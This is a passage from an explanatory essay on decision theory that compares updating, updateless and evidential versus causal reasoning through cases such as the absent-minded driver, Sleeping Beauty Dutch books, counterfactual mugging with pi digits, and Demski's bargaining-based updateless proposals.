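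DiGiovanni expanded on this method in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026). He imagines a friend who plays a dice game at a casino because playing seems like a good idea, and then picks probabilities that make the game profitable. The friend has reasoned backwards, since the odds should have been the reason for playing. DiGiovanni thinks a strong feeling about what to do in a thought experiment can help you find reasons, but isn't a reason itself. Someone who insists that X has a probability of 50% because they don't want to take Christiano's bet seems to be reasoning backwards in much the same way.

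You do get that 50% if you update by ruling out only the worlds in which nobody is in your situation. With many copies, somebody sees "true" whether or not X is true, so you rule out nothing and keep the prior. An evidential reasoner who follows this rule makes the right bet. But the rule is hard to accept as an account of what you should believe, because in a large enough universe it prevents you from learning anything from an instrument that sometimes fails, since somebody gets each possible reading.

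DiGiovanni argues that this rule can fail even as a guide to betting. Suppose you are one of ten people, and God tosses a fair coin. On heads, he puts a red jacket on one person at random, and on tails, he puts one on everybody. He then offers each person in red a bet that wins 1 + C dollars on heads and loses $1 on tails. You are wearing red. Under this rule, you still give heads a 50% chance, because someone was going to wear red however the coin landed. If you care only about your own money, you will accept whenever C is above zero. But before the toss, you had a 5% chance of being in red on heads and a 50% chance of being in red on tails, so accepting loses money on average unless C is above 9.

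The problem here is that you don't use the evidence at all, because you don't update on your jacket and, since you ignore the other people's money, you don't account for how many of them are in red either. DiGiovanni makes the same point about people who care about each other's money and whose choices are strongly linked but not certain to match. This is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't affect someone who chooses a policy by the prior. That person gives the two cases their original weights of 5% and 50% and declines unless C is above 9.

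A critic in the comments compared updating and evidential evaluation to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but if you follow both and add red twice, the paint isn't purple. Likewise, you can allow for the number of people in your situation by adjusting the probabilities or by adding up their winnings, but you shouldn't do both. DiGiovanni replied that the two have different purposes, since updating is about what to believe and evidential evaluation is about what to do. He also denied that he was trying to make purple paint, meaning to follow the policy that looked best beforehand.

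DiGiovanni argues persuasively that someone who sees "true" should be 99% sure of X, whatever their decision theory and however generous they are. But this doesn't settle whether to take the bet, because you can be 99% sure of X and still use the prior when you add up everyone's winnings. DiGiovanni can't easily object that your belief then doesn't affect your choice, since he rejects the demand that you always act on your beliefs. He thinks an updater who expected the game should commit to the better policy and carry it out, even if they would otherwise have chosen differently.

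DiGiovanni also needs the claim that if you haven't committed, the world where X is false should count for only 1%. A similar claim has some appeal in the mugging, because the heads world never happened and nobody in the actual world loses anything if you refuse. In a single calculator bet, an updater can say that X is almost certainly true, so the copies will almost certainly win. But if the copies bet on all 200 statements, they lose $90,100. If DiGiovanni sees each choice as linked to the others, he can decline as well. He has to accept the loss only if the copies bet on each statement separately, with no earlier commitment and no link between the bets.

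## Forgetful agents: the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty

Pressing the button and taking the calculator bet both require updating and evidential evaluation, so either of those could be the source of the error. Economists and philosophers found the same difficulty in puzzles about a single person who forgets, with no predictors or copies.

### The absent-minded driver

You are in a bar, planning your drive home. Home is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If you pass both exits, you end up at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when you reach one, you won't remember whether you have already passed the other.

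Piccione and Rubinstein, who invented the case, start with a driver who can't randomize. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so the best plan is to continue and sleep at the motel. Under that plan, when you reach an exit, you are equally likely to be at either one. Exiting then seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so you want to exit. But if you always exit, you must be at the first exit, so you should continue, which makes exiting seem better again.

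You can do better by letting chance decide. If you continue with probability p at each exit, you get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest when p is 2/3, and the plan then earns 4/3.

Now suppose you follow this plan and come to an exit. Over many such trips, you would see the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so the probability that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. You consider switching to a new value of p for this exit and any later one. If you are at the first exit, the new plan is worth 4p − 3p². If you are at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The average is

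0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is largest when p is 1/3. Switching seems to raise your expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, so you abandon the plan, even though you knew in the bar that you would reach an exit. And the switch is a mistake on average, because a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit earns only 1.

The only plan that this way of reasoning would leave alone is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19.

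### Changing one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and should treat the choice at the other exit as fixed. If you would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, your options at this one are worth

exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

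Exiting and continuing have the same expected payoff, so you have no reason to depart from the plan. You have updated on being at an exit and believe there is a 60% chance that it is the first, but you evaluate your choice causally.

The tie removes the reason to abandon the plan without giving you a reason to follow it. The tie also depends on being able to randomize. Wei Dai notes in a post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that if you can't randomize, no choice passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, although always continuing is still the best plan.

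In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply that holding the driver's choice at the other exit fixed is only one possible assumption. They ask, as an evidential reasoner would, why a driver should think that changing their mind now is no evidence about what they will do later in identical circumstances.

They also propose a test in which a program drives for you, continuing with probability 2/3. At each exit, you can type Y to keep the program, or N to replace it with one that continues with some other probability from then on. They think a rational driver should always type Y. But suppose the replacement continues with probability 1/3. Typing N now also affects what happens at any later exit, so even a causal updater who expects to type Y at the other exit will prefer N, which has an expected payoff of 1.8 rather than 1.6.

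The offer changes the problem, so always typing Y is no longer the best plan. Typing N lowers your expected payoff from 4/3 to 1 at the first exit but raises it from 2 to 3 at the second. If you type N with probability 1/4 each time the program asks, you average 1.375, slightly more than 4/3. A causal updater who follows this plan has no reason to depart from it, because typing Y and typing N are then both worth 5/3. The temptation to type N is therefore a sign that the new option is useful, rather than a sign of a flaw in causal evaluation.

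Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, who wants to switch to 1/3, isn't fully evidential either. That driver changes p but keeps the 0.6, although the chance of being at the first exit depends on p too. A commenter on Dai's post replaced 0.6 with 1/(1 + p), which gives an expected payoff of

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This quantity is largest when p is about 0.53, and that plan earns about 1.28. The commenter also explained that you shouldn't maximize it because a trip that passes both exits involves two decisions but has only one payoff, and the formula counts that payoff twice. Psy-Kosh's deciders made the same mistake when each took credit for the whole donation.

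### Sleeping Beauty

The 0.6 is controversial, and the disagreement is easier to see in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each time, she has no memory of any earlier waking and can't tell what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

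Halfers answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. Thirding applies the self-indication assumption, so it faces the presumptuous philosopher problem.

One way to choose between the answers is to see which of them would leave Beauty open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a bet on tails, and each time she wakes, he sells her a bet on heads.

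| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday, on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday, on heads | Not offered | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who evaluates causally thinks each bet is fair, so she will accept them all if the bookie adds a small bonus. A thirder refuses to bet on heads when she wakes, and so does a halfer who evaluates evidentially. This halfer assumes that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice on both days, so the waking bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 to her. Frank Arntzenius had already noticed that such a halfer would calculate differently, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that this protects her from Hitchcock's bets. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this to defend halfing, arguing that causal evaluation doesn't suit the problem.

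To see how beliefs and evaluation combine, suppose someone offers Beauty a bet on tails every time she wakes. The bet wins $1 on tails. How much would she risk losing on heads?

| Beauty's view | Causal evaluation | Evidential evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | $1 | $2 |
| Thirder | $2 | $4 |

On Sunday, she can see that the bet will win twice on tails and lose once on heads, so the right limit is $2. The causal halfer ignores the second waking, while the evidential thirder counts it twice, in both her probability and her winnings. The calculator bet had the same pattern, with limits of $1, $99, $99 and $9,801.

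According to Conitzer, Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books in problems of this kind. Let c be the halfer's probability for a world, n the number of times Beauty wakes there, and x what one bet pays there. An evidential halfer multiplies x by n because she makes the same bet n times. A causal thirder multiplies c by n because that world contains n wakings. Either way, she accepts the bet when

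Σ over all worlds of c × n × x

is above zero.

The same pairing works for the driver. A halfer gives each complete trip its original probability and splits it equally between the exits that the trip passes. If you plan to continue with probability 2/3, you then give the first exit a probability of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, not 0.6. These are the plans that each kind of driver would settle on:

| Driver's view | Causal evaluation | Evidential evaluation |
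|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Continue with probability 0.74 | Continue with probability 2/3 |
| Thirder | Continue with probability 2/3 | Continue with probability 0.53 |

An evidential halfer assigns a plan the same value at an exit as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this point to Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern. The causal halfer's plan earns about 1.32, a little less than 4/3.

### Conitzer's three rooms

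Conitzer's Dutch book shows that Briggs's result doesn't hold everywhere, so someone who evaluates evidentially can't always update safely by being a halfer. Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, and Conitzer drops this assumption.

In this version, the experimenters always wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, in a room whose color she can see. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's. She still forgets Monday before Tuesday.

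The bookie offers her two kinds of bet. On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin comes up "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it came up "opposite". There are four equally likely sequences of rooms:

| Bet | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
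| Sunday | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | Not offered | +9 | +9 | Not offered |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If Beauty accepts every bet, she loses 2 whatever happens. The Sunday bet gains 1 on average, so whether she avoids the loss depends on what she does when she wakes.

Suppose she wakes in a white room, which rules out the sequence black followed by grey. In each of the other three sequences, exactly one of her two wakings is in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each sequence has a probability of 1/3. The probability of "opposite" is therefore 2/3.

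On causal evaluation, the bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she declines. On evidential evaluation, accepting is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black room, because the two colors play identical parts in the problem. If the coin came up "opposite", she expects to win 9 on both days, so the bet is worth

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4.

She accepts, whether she is a halfer or a thirder, and she does the same in a black room.

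Before the experiment, she could have worked out that always accepting the waking bet would lose 0.5 × 24 − 0.5 × 18 = 3 on average. Conitzer attributes her error to a selection effect. When she is in a white room, she counts what she would win by accepting in a black room. But accepting in a black room loses money only if the sequence is black followed by grey, and she has just ruled that out. Finnveden's mathematicians made the same error when they counted the bets of people who had proved the other statement but ignored the case where only those people bet and lose.

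She could escape by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you should expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless you know a reason why the side matters. The link doesn't have to be very strong, since Beauty accepts as long as accepting in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black room by more than 1/3.

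Conitzer shows that the loss doesn't depend on amnesia by replacing Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one of whom wakes in white rooms and the other in black. If the twins follow evidential decision theory, they lose money in the same way. The bookie also needs no inside information, since he could go through the same sleep and amnesia as Beauty and still know which bets to offer.

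Conitzer considers this a serious problem for evidential decision theory, but grants that its defenders might fall back on cases where a choice is evidence about a brain lesion or a predictor, which the Dutch book doesn't cover. However, an evidential Beauty who keeps the prior values the waking bet at −3 and declines it. Giving up either updating or evidential evaluation would therefore prevent the loss.

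### The earlier cases without evidential evaluation

An updater can therefore try keeping the posterior and evaluating choices causally.

In the button case, let b be your probability that humanity survived. Pressing can't change b, so pressing is worth 1,000b − 1 and not pressing is worth 1,000b. You therefore don't press, whatever b is.

In the calculator case, your own bet is worth −$9.01, so you decline. You don't control the other copies' bets, but they all reason the same way and so avoid the loss too.

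The case with a million rooms is harder. When Omega asks you, the chance of heads is about 99.9%. If everyone else would say H, you should say H too, because that saves humanity if the coin landed heads. If everyone else would say T, humanity is lost on heads whatever you say, so your answer matters only on tails, where you are the only person Omega asked, and you should say T. "Everyone says H" and "everyone says T" are therefore both stable, and causal evaluation allows the best plan but doesn't single it out.

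Even a small doubt about the others can make H the wrong answer, though, because your H can help only if all 999,999 of them also say H. If each of them independently had a 7 in a million chance of saying T, the chance that they would all say H would be about 1 in 1,000, and T would be the better answer. In a crowd of ordinary people, you could hardly be confident that fewer than seven would say T. So a causal updater would probably say T in practice, and would say H only among people who were almost certain to agree, such as copies who all expect one another to say H.

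In the counterfactual mugging, a causal updater still refuses to pay unless they think they may be Omega's simulation. They also refuse in the symmetric version, where Omega asks on both heads and tails, and so miss out on a guaranteed $9,900. Causal evaluation therefore avoids the loss in the button and calculator cases, but not in every case where updating departs from the best plan.

### When causal evaluation can reach the best plan

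Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea that you might be a simulation can be pushed. In one of their examples, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75% of the time. You can model this by supposing that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. A thirder then gives equal probability to three possibilities: being real after heads, being real after tails, and being the simulation. On causal evaluation, taking one box is better by

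1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

Using the prior probabilities, taking one box is better by $750,000 − $251,000 = $499,000, exactly one and a half times as much. The predictor makes you face the choice one and a half times on average, once on heads and twice on tails.

This relation holds whenever exact copies face the same choice, and it explains why the pairing of thirding with causal evaluation works. If you shift your plan slightly towards some action, the prior average changes by roughly the sum of what the shift does at each point where you choose. A causal thirder considers those points one at a time and weights them by how often they are expected to occur. The result is the same sum divided by the expected number of choices. For the absent-minded driver, continuing beats exiting by

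(4 − 6p)/(1 + p),

where 4 − 6p is the rate at which the value of the plan rises with p, and 1 + p is the expected number of exits that you reach. Both the driver's advantage from continuing and the slope of the plan's value are zero at 2/3.

So a plan is stable for a causal thirder exactly when its prior average doesn't slope upwards in the direction of any action. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the ex ante optimal policy always passes this test. But other plans can pass too, because the test depends only on the slope at the plan itself, which can be zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. "Everyone says H" passes because shifting everyone slightly towards T breaks unanimity on heads and gains very little on tails.

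Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and to people who resemble you without being exact copies. The conditions depend on how the other party's behavior varies with yours:

- If you could reproduce the other party's behavior by running a fixed number of simulations of you and applying some rule to their choices, you can treat yourself as possibly one of the simulations. The best plan is then stable. Mathematically, the other party's chance of each action must be a polynomial in your own probabilities, with no negative coefficients.
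- If the behavior varies continuously with yours, you can approximate it with more and more simulations. Some sequence of stable plans for the approximations then approaches the best plans.
- If the behavior is also smooth enough to have a rate of change everywhere, you can assign suitable self-locating beliefs directly, without imagining any simulations. The best plan is again stable.

In each case, the choices at different times must involve independent randomization.

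One of their examples shows that a stable plan can be the worst one available. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Theodora has to choose twice, with amnesia in between. Dorothea gains only if Theodora cooperates both times. Theodora's chance of cooperating rises with Dorothea's, as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. Three plans are stable. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best possible plan and earns about 2.19. Never cooperating earns about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst possible plan and earns about 1.68.

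The best plan can be impossible to justify in this way when payoffs jump suddenly as the plan changes. For example, Omega might pay $1,000 only to people who press the left of two buttons with probability exactly 1/2, while pressing the left button costs $1. The best plan is to toss a fair coin, but Omega's payment jumps at 1/2 and so has no rate of change there, which means these methods don't apply. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, causal evaluation cannot make the best plan stable under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. By "reasonable", they mean beliefs that give some probability to your being each exact copy of you that might exist, and none to your being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

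Cooper and colleagues also let you give positive probability to being in a position where someone would have different observations from yours, and this condition matters more for the mugging. They need it even for a prisoner's dilemma between twins if the twins wear shoes of different colors, because otherwise each twin would know which one she is and would defect under causal evaluation. In the mugging, you could hear that the coin landed tails and still give a 50% chance to being Omega's prediction of you on heads, in which case you would pay. But someone who has fully updated on tails can't believe that, so causal evaluation reaches the best plan here only if you give up part of the update.

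## Cases where refusing to update looks wrong

An updateless agent pays Omega, doesn't press the button, and declines the calculator bet. But it must also keep acting on its prior no matter how much it learns, which in some cases looks as strange as anything an updating agent does.

### The same coin, week after week

Suppose you pay Omega $100, and a week later it asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. It will ask every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in each week that you would have paid on tails.

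Abram Demski published this case in 2024 as an argument against relying on a fixed prior. Judged by the prior, every week's payment is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent always pays. Demski assumes that every dollar is worth the same to you and that later weeks count for less, to keep the totals finite. He expected many people to pay happily for the first few weeks, while heads still felt like a real possibility, but he thought that by the hundredth week they might feel foolish for giving up so much for the sake of an outcome that never happened.

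Wei Dai replied that paying still seemed fine to him. Another commenter thought the case was much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Over fifty years, you would pay $260,000 on tails and would have received $26 million on heads.

Dai seems right. You were already certain of tails in the first week, and nothing you learn later is evidence about the coin. If that certainty was no reason to refuse then, it is no reason to refuse in the hundredth week. Someone who pays at first and later stops may be running short of money, and an updateless agent can allow for that by giving each further $100 a higher utility. Demski later granted that the case persuades only people who already share his intuition.

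### Orders from imaginary lizards

Demski's better argument is about the other possible worlds in the prior. An agent that has to learn about the world needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to a great many worlds, including some very odd ones. Suppose your prior gave some probability to waking up in Lizard World instead of on Earth, and the lizards there richly reward anyone who would act like an updater on Earth. You wake up on Earth, and Omega asks you for $100.

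Let x be the prior probability of Lizard World, and let the lizards' reward be $10 million. A policy of refusing Omega is worth 10,000,000x dollars, and a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − x). Refusing is better when x is above about 1 in 2,000. An updateless agent would then refuse because of the lizards' reward, although it knows it isn't in their world. Here the lizards reward something an updater would do anyway, but they could just as well reward people who never eat apples on Earth, in which case the updateless agent would give up apples.

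Dai asked why this was a special problem for updateless agents, since an updater might believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. He thought a reasonable prior would solve both problems. Demski thought the problem was significantly worse for updateless agents. An updater who can see that they are on Earth can ignore Lizard World and worry only about gods who might still be real, while an updateless agent has to keep considering every world that had significant probability in its prior.

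Another commenter suggested that lizards who reward a habit would cancel out lizards who punish it, but Demski doubted that everything would cancel. He admitted he had overstated the problem but still expected an agent with a carelessly chosen broad prior would often be guided more by worlds it isn't in than by what it knows about its own.

A requirement that Demski calls eventual learning would prevent this. At any time, the agent chooses policies using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time if it had been updating, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. If the agent lags by more than a few minutes, it pays in the original mugging, because the beliefs it uses date from before the toss. In the weekly version, it pays until those beliefs include the coin's result, then stops for good.

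Demski isn't sure that rationality requires eventual learning. An obvious objection to the requirement is that, before the toss, the agent would want to rewrite itself to never stop paying. Demski replied that he knew of no proof that updateless agents would keep their own rule either, and that an agent with a broad, foolish prior probably wouldn't. The results he and colleagues sketched in 2025 apply only under assumptions such as fairness.

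### A digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. You can't work out the digit in your head, so before Omega speaks, you think odd and even are equally likely. A policy of paying therefore seems to be worth $4,950, as in the original mugging. But if the digit is even, it could never have been odd, so you would be giving up $100 for the sake of a world that was never possible, rather than one that might have existed, as in the original.

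*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) concludes that an agent seems to need a fixed prior over mathematics if it bets on digits of pi as it would on coins and wouldn't want to rewrite its own decision rule. It would then have to keep paying even after the digit became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

It isn't clear what such a prior would look like. In ordinary probability theory, a mathematical truth has probability 1 because it holds in every possible world. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops a version of Bayesianism that lets people be uncertain about logical facts and revise their beliefs when they learn them. But for the mugging, you also need to know what you would do if pi had a different digit.

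*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) describes one attempt at a logical prior. It scores every complete mathematical theory, consistent or not, by the chance that the theory passes a randomly chosen test of local consistency. Consistent theories score 1, and a single statement gets the score of the best theory that includes it. The attempt ran into trouble with statements such as "if this digit of pi were different, the agent would pay". A theory with a wrong digit must contain a contradiction, which could just as easily affect the calculation of what the agent would do as the calculation of pi.

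Another candidate is universal induction, which gives more prior probability to sequences that a short computer program can produce. A short program can print pi, but printing a sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it takes a longer program. As *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains, a powerful universal inductor therefore favors the correct digits of pi from the start. It would refuse to pay even though it had not updated on anything.

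Some impossible worlds may not make sense. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives the example of an agent whose method of choosing uses a standard way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts. There is no good answer to what this agent would choose if matrices couldn't be broken up that way.

### How much had you worked out?

Even with a good mathematical prior, your answer would depend on how much mathematics you had done when you fixed your policy. You would pay if you fixed it before working out the digit, and refuse if you fixed it afterwards. With a coin toss, the natural moment to go back to is just before the coin landed, but a digit of pi has no such moment. Suppose Omega had used the second digit after the decimal point, which is 4. You probably learned that at school, so to find a prior that recommends paying, you would have to go back to your beliefs as a small child. It is hard to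 see why your ignorance at that age should cost you $100 today.

One commenter argued that even before you calculate the digit, you should want to act on the result. Suppose you plan to work out the digit whenever Omega asks for money, and to pay only if it is odd. If the digit is even, you refuse and keep your $100. If it is odd, Omega simulates you being told that it is even. The simulated you calculates that it is odd and pays, so the real you gets $10,000. This plan is worth $5,000 on average, $50 more than always paying.

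The plan relies on Omega letting the simulated you calculate correctly. Another commenter concluded that the problem isn't well defined, because if the digit is odd, nobody could correctly verify that it is even and then decide whether to pay. Omega could rig the simulated calculation so that it always comes out even. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 again, but for the familiar reason that you might be the simulation, since your own calculation might be the faulty one.

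You can also avoid impossible worlds by asking why Omega chose that digit. If it could have picked any of a thousand digits without checking them first, about half of them are odd. Your uncertainty is then about Omega's choice, and you can treat it like a coin toss.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A commenter on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggested updating on what you work out but not on what you observe. You would then pay in the original mugging and refuse in the pi version. An agent like this never has a reason to avoid thinking and can still cooperate in many realistic cases where people predict one another. The commenter accepted that it would do badly in a world full of muggings about pi, but saw no reason to expect such a world.

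Soto objected that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, a point he traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The commenter replied that you can draw the line for a particular agent by separating what it senses from what it calculates itself. This makes the line sharper but gives odd results. Someone who calculates the 10,000th digit refuses to pay, while someone who looks it up in a table pays, though both know the same thing.

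The compromise can also lead evidential reasoners to double count. Finnveden's mathematicians lost money by updating on proofs, which this rule requires.

### No-mega and the choice of prior

No-mega, the being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega, raises the same question about physical facts. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* worked out when paying is best, using simpler payoffs of 10 for receiving the reward and −1 for paying Omega. Let p be the probability that the being you meet is No-mega, so that it is Omega with probability 1 − p. The two policies are then worth

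pay Omega if it asks: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5(1 − p)

refuse: p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p.

Paying is better when 4.5(1 − p) is more than 10p, which is true when p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. With Nesov's payoffs, the threshold is about 0.33. If both beings offer the same reward, the threshold can't rise above one third, however large the reward.

The commenter concluded that the usual explanations of why updateless agents pay are incomplete and misleading. An updateless agent pays only if its prior makes No-mega less than about half as likely as Omega, so if you think they are equally likely, you should refuse. But you can imagine a third being that rewards people who would have paid Omega. If it is as likely as No-mega and offers the same amount, their effects cancel out, and you should pay.

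As before, you can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega has turned up, since that would be updating. The rule from the case with practice tosses, which is to take as given whatever Omega's prediction takes as given, doesn't help either, because in worlds where you never meet Omega, No-mega still asks what you would do if you did.

The case for paying therefore works only if No-mega was improbable to begin with, and the mugging itself gives no evidence that it was. Demski argues more generally that a policy that is best by the prior is good only if the prior was good. People also don't know exactly what their priors are, so they may have to learn which one to use. Dai isn't sure that a prior is just a matter of personal opinion, and thinks it is partly the job of philosophy to find out what our priors should be.

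### A trade-off with no general solution

Soto argues that no general rule will tell you what to update on, because every piece of information involves the same trade-off. Knowing a digit of pi, for example, is useful whenever you need that digit. But if you let your choices depend on it, you stop cooperating with the person you would have been if the digit had been different, and you lose the average gain from paying muggers.

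You will probably never meet Omega, but Soto thinks similar problems are common when people try to predict one another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. If you plan to watch the other driver and swerve only if they keep going, and they know this, they will keep going. If you commit early to never swerving, they may swerve instead, but you will crash if they have made the same commitment.

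Soto argues that learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use would leave you open to the same exploitation, because that decision would itself depend on everything you had learned. If it didn't, you would just be updateless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they respond to it however their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the trade-off is about which information agents let their actions depend on. Agents have to decide this using their priors, and agents with different priors may make choices that lead to a crash.

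In the original mugging, knowing how the coin landed is useful only for deciding whether to pay. Letting your choice depend on it saves you $100 on tails but costs you $10,000 on heads, so you should pay if your prior contains nothing like No-mega or the lizards. But Soto's argument gives you no reason to choose that prior over another, or to go back to a prior if you have already updated.

### Thinking of something new

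In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case, since it applies only to possibilities that already have a probability. A closed-minded agent sticks to its old plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of the possibility, and follows the policy that is best by that prior.

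In their example, Alice plays Chicken against someone who moves first and can predict what she will do. She loses 1 if she alone swerves, 10 if they crash, and nothing if only he swerves. She plans never to swerve, so that he will foresee this and swerve himself. But he keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve. Let c be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to crazy predictors. Never swerving is worth −10c and swerving when he keeps going is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. A causal updater would swerve whatever c was, because by then they would lose 1 by swerving and 10 by not swerving.

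A sane predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that she will think of crazy predictors and swerve when he keeps going, he will keep going, and she will lose 1 where a more stubborn player would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also be safe from this trick. They prefer to follow the best policy, even though this sometimes lets others exploit the agent.

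An open-minded agent pays in the original mugging. It always knew that the coin might land tails, so seeing tails gives it no reason to revise its prior. For the same reason, it pays every week in Demski's version. But if it has never thought of No-mega, hearing about it might change its answer. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, an agent that thinks of a new possibility should keep the same ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Heads and tails would therefore stay equally likely. But the rule doesn't determine how probable No-mega should be, and whether the agent should pay depends on that probability.

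### Letting the possibilities bargain

Demski wants to let the prior change in more ways than this. LessWrong's summary page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. His own approach treats choosing a policy as a bargain between different possibilities.

In a small example from 2024, you have $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, all because of the same coin. Instead of averaging your final wealth on heads and tails, you multiply the two amounts:

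| Times you pay | Final wealth on tails | Final wealth on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

You should therefore pay twice and then stop, whereas you would pay all five times if you averaged. If Omega asks only once, as in the original mugging, multiplying leads you to pay as long as you have more than about $101.

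In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turned this idea into a fuller proposal. His main example is a superintelligent machine that has to find out what people value. Suppose people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and the machine can quickly learn which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value them, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value those. By the prior, learning what people value and acting on it is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. An updateless machine will therefore use what it learns.

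But suppose people care just as much about what the machine would have made in the other possible world. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, and finding out is still worth 95, so the machine makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. One commenter thought this was the right answer for people with such values. Demski replied that the 50% represents ignorance about what people really value, and that if they value puppies, the machine has caused an avoidable catastrophe.

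His remedy is to divide the prior into hypotheses and start from what an updater would do. The agent then chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that starting point. This rules out always making rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis would lose 90. Demski points out a weakness. If any gain for one hypothesis is an equal loss for another, no change can benefit both, so the product is never above zero. The agent then has no reason to make a change, even one that would help every other hypothesis and leave those two unaffected.

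Under this rule, whether you should pay in the original mugging depends on how you divide up the prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, you should refuse, because paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis with no compensation from the heads hypothesis. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, you should pay, because paying gains $4,950 on average under that hypothesis.
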